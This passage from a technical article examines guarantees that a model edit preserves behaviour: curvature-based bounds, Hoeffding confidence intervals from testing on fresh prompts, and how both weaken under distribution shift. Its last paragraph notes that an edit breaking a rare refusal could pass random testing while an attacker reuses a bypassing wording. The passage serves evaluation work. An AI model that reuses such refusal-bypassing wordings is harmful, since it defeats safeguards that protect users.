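The bound also treats layers as independent. In the two-weight network, dropping the interaction between the layers halves the estimate for the update (0.1, 0.1), from 0.04 to 0.02. K-FAC further assumes that inputs and gradients are independent, and the program estimates both factors from a finite sample. A difference in scaling between the estimate and the measurement might explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the ratio between them varies by a factor of more than 400.

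Low estimated curvature also does not guarantee that CrispEdit preserves more than ordinary training does. On the same model and task, divergence on retained questions was 0.75 for CrispEdit, 0.62 for ordinary unlearning and 0.15 for CurvDelta. CrispEdit still had higher utility than ordinary unlearning (61.5% against 58.1%), so a larger shift in probabilities does not always mean worse answers.

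An editor can measure the divergence on the preservation set directly by running the original and edited models on it, so the curvature estimate is more useful for choosing an update than for certifying one.

### Testing on fresh prompts

To make a claim about prompts outside the preservation set, a developer can finish the edit, draw new prompts at random and count how many answers changed. Let p be the true share of changed answers across the whole distribution and p̂ the share in a sample of n independent prompts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that

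P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 10,000 prompts, t is about 1.4 percentage points. If 300 of the 10,000 answers changed, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the edit changes between 1.6% and 4.4% of answers on that distribution. With 1,000 prompts the margin is 4.3 points, and with 100,000 it is 0.4. The inequality is loose when changes are rare. If none of the 10,000 answers changed, it gives an upper limit of 1.4%, while the earlier formula for that case gives 0.03%.

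This is a rigorous version of claim (d), about performance on the distribution. It requires no knowledge of the model's weights or training. The developer can let the model write complete answers, so the test includes errors that build up during generation. The score can be any measure that stays between 0 and 1, such as whether a judge finds the new answer worse. Loss has no upper limit, so the developer would have to cap it first.

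The guarantee requires that the prompts be independent and that they not influence the edit. If 10,000 questions come from 500 documents, with 20 questions on each, the margin could be as large as 6.1 points instead of 1.4, because the model may tend to get questions about the same document all right or all wrong. A developer who tests 20 edited models on the same prompts and keeps the best one needs a margin of 1.8 points. The guarantee also covers only the average across all prompts. If 1% of the prompts require a particular skill, only about 100 test it, and the margin for that skill alone is about 14 points.

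### What happens under distribution shift

Each guarantee relies on different assumptions, and each fails differently when users send prompts unlike those in the sample.

| | Exact input projection | Curvature bound | Fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Changes in a matrix's outputs on preserved inputs | Estimated shift in probabilities on the preservation set | Share of changed answers on the sampled distribution |
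| Main assumptions | Exact null space, with all updates inside it | Small updates, independent layers, K-FAC | Independent prompts that did not influence the edit |
| Effect of a shift | New inputs can lie outside the protected subspace | Flat directions can be steep for new texts | New kinds of prompt can fail without affecting the measured share |

For curvature methods, the estimated damage on new texts is ½dᵀG′d, where G′ is the Gauss-Newton matrix for those texts. As in the earlier formula for input energy, the update does harm only if it moves along directions the new texts use. If a direction has a curvature of 0.0001 on English web text and 1 on Urdu text, the same update along it does 10,000 times as much estimated damage on Urdu. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment on OLMo, deleting low-curvature directions damaged arithmetic and recall of rare facts. CrispEdit and CurvDelta put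 their changes in the same kind of directions, which suggests that the risk is real for rare skills.

A developer who knows how much real prompts differ from the tested distribution can calculate how much a statistical guarantee weakens. Suppose the test shows that at most 4.4% of answers change. If 10% of real prompts come from an entirely new source and the rest from the tested distribution, the share of changed answers could be as high as 0.9 × 4.4% + 10%, or about 14%. If there is no new source, but some kinds of prompt become up to five times as common, the limit is 5 × 4.4%, or 22%.

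No such calculation covers a user who searches for failures. An edit that breaks one correct refusal in 5,000 could easily pass a test on 10,000 random prompts, but an attacker who finds a wording that gets past the refusal can use it every time.
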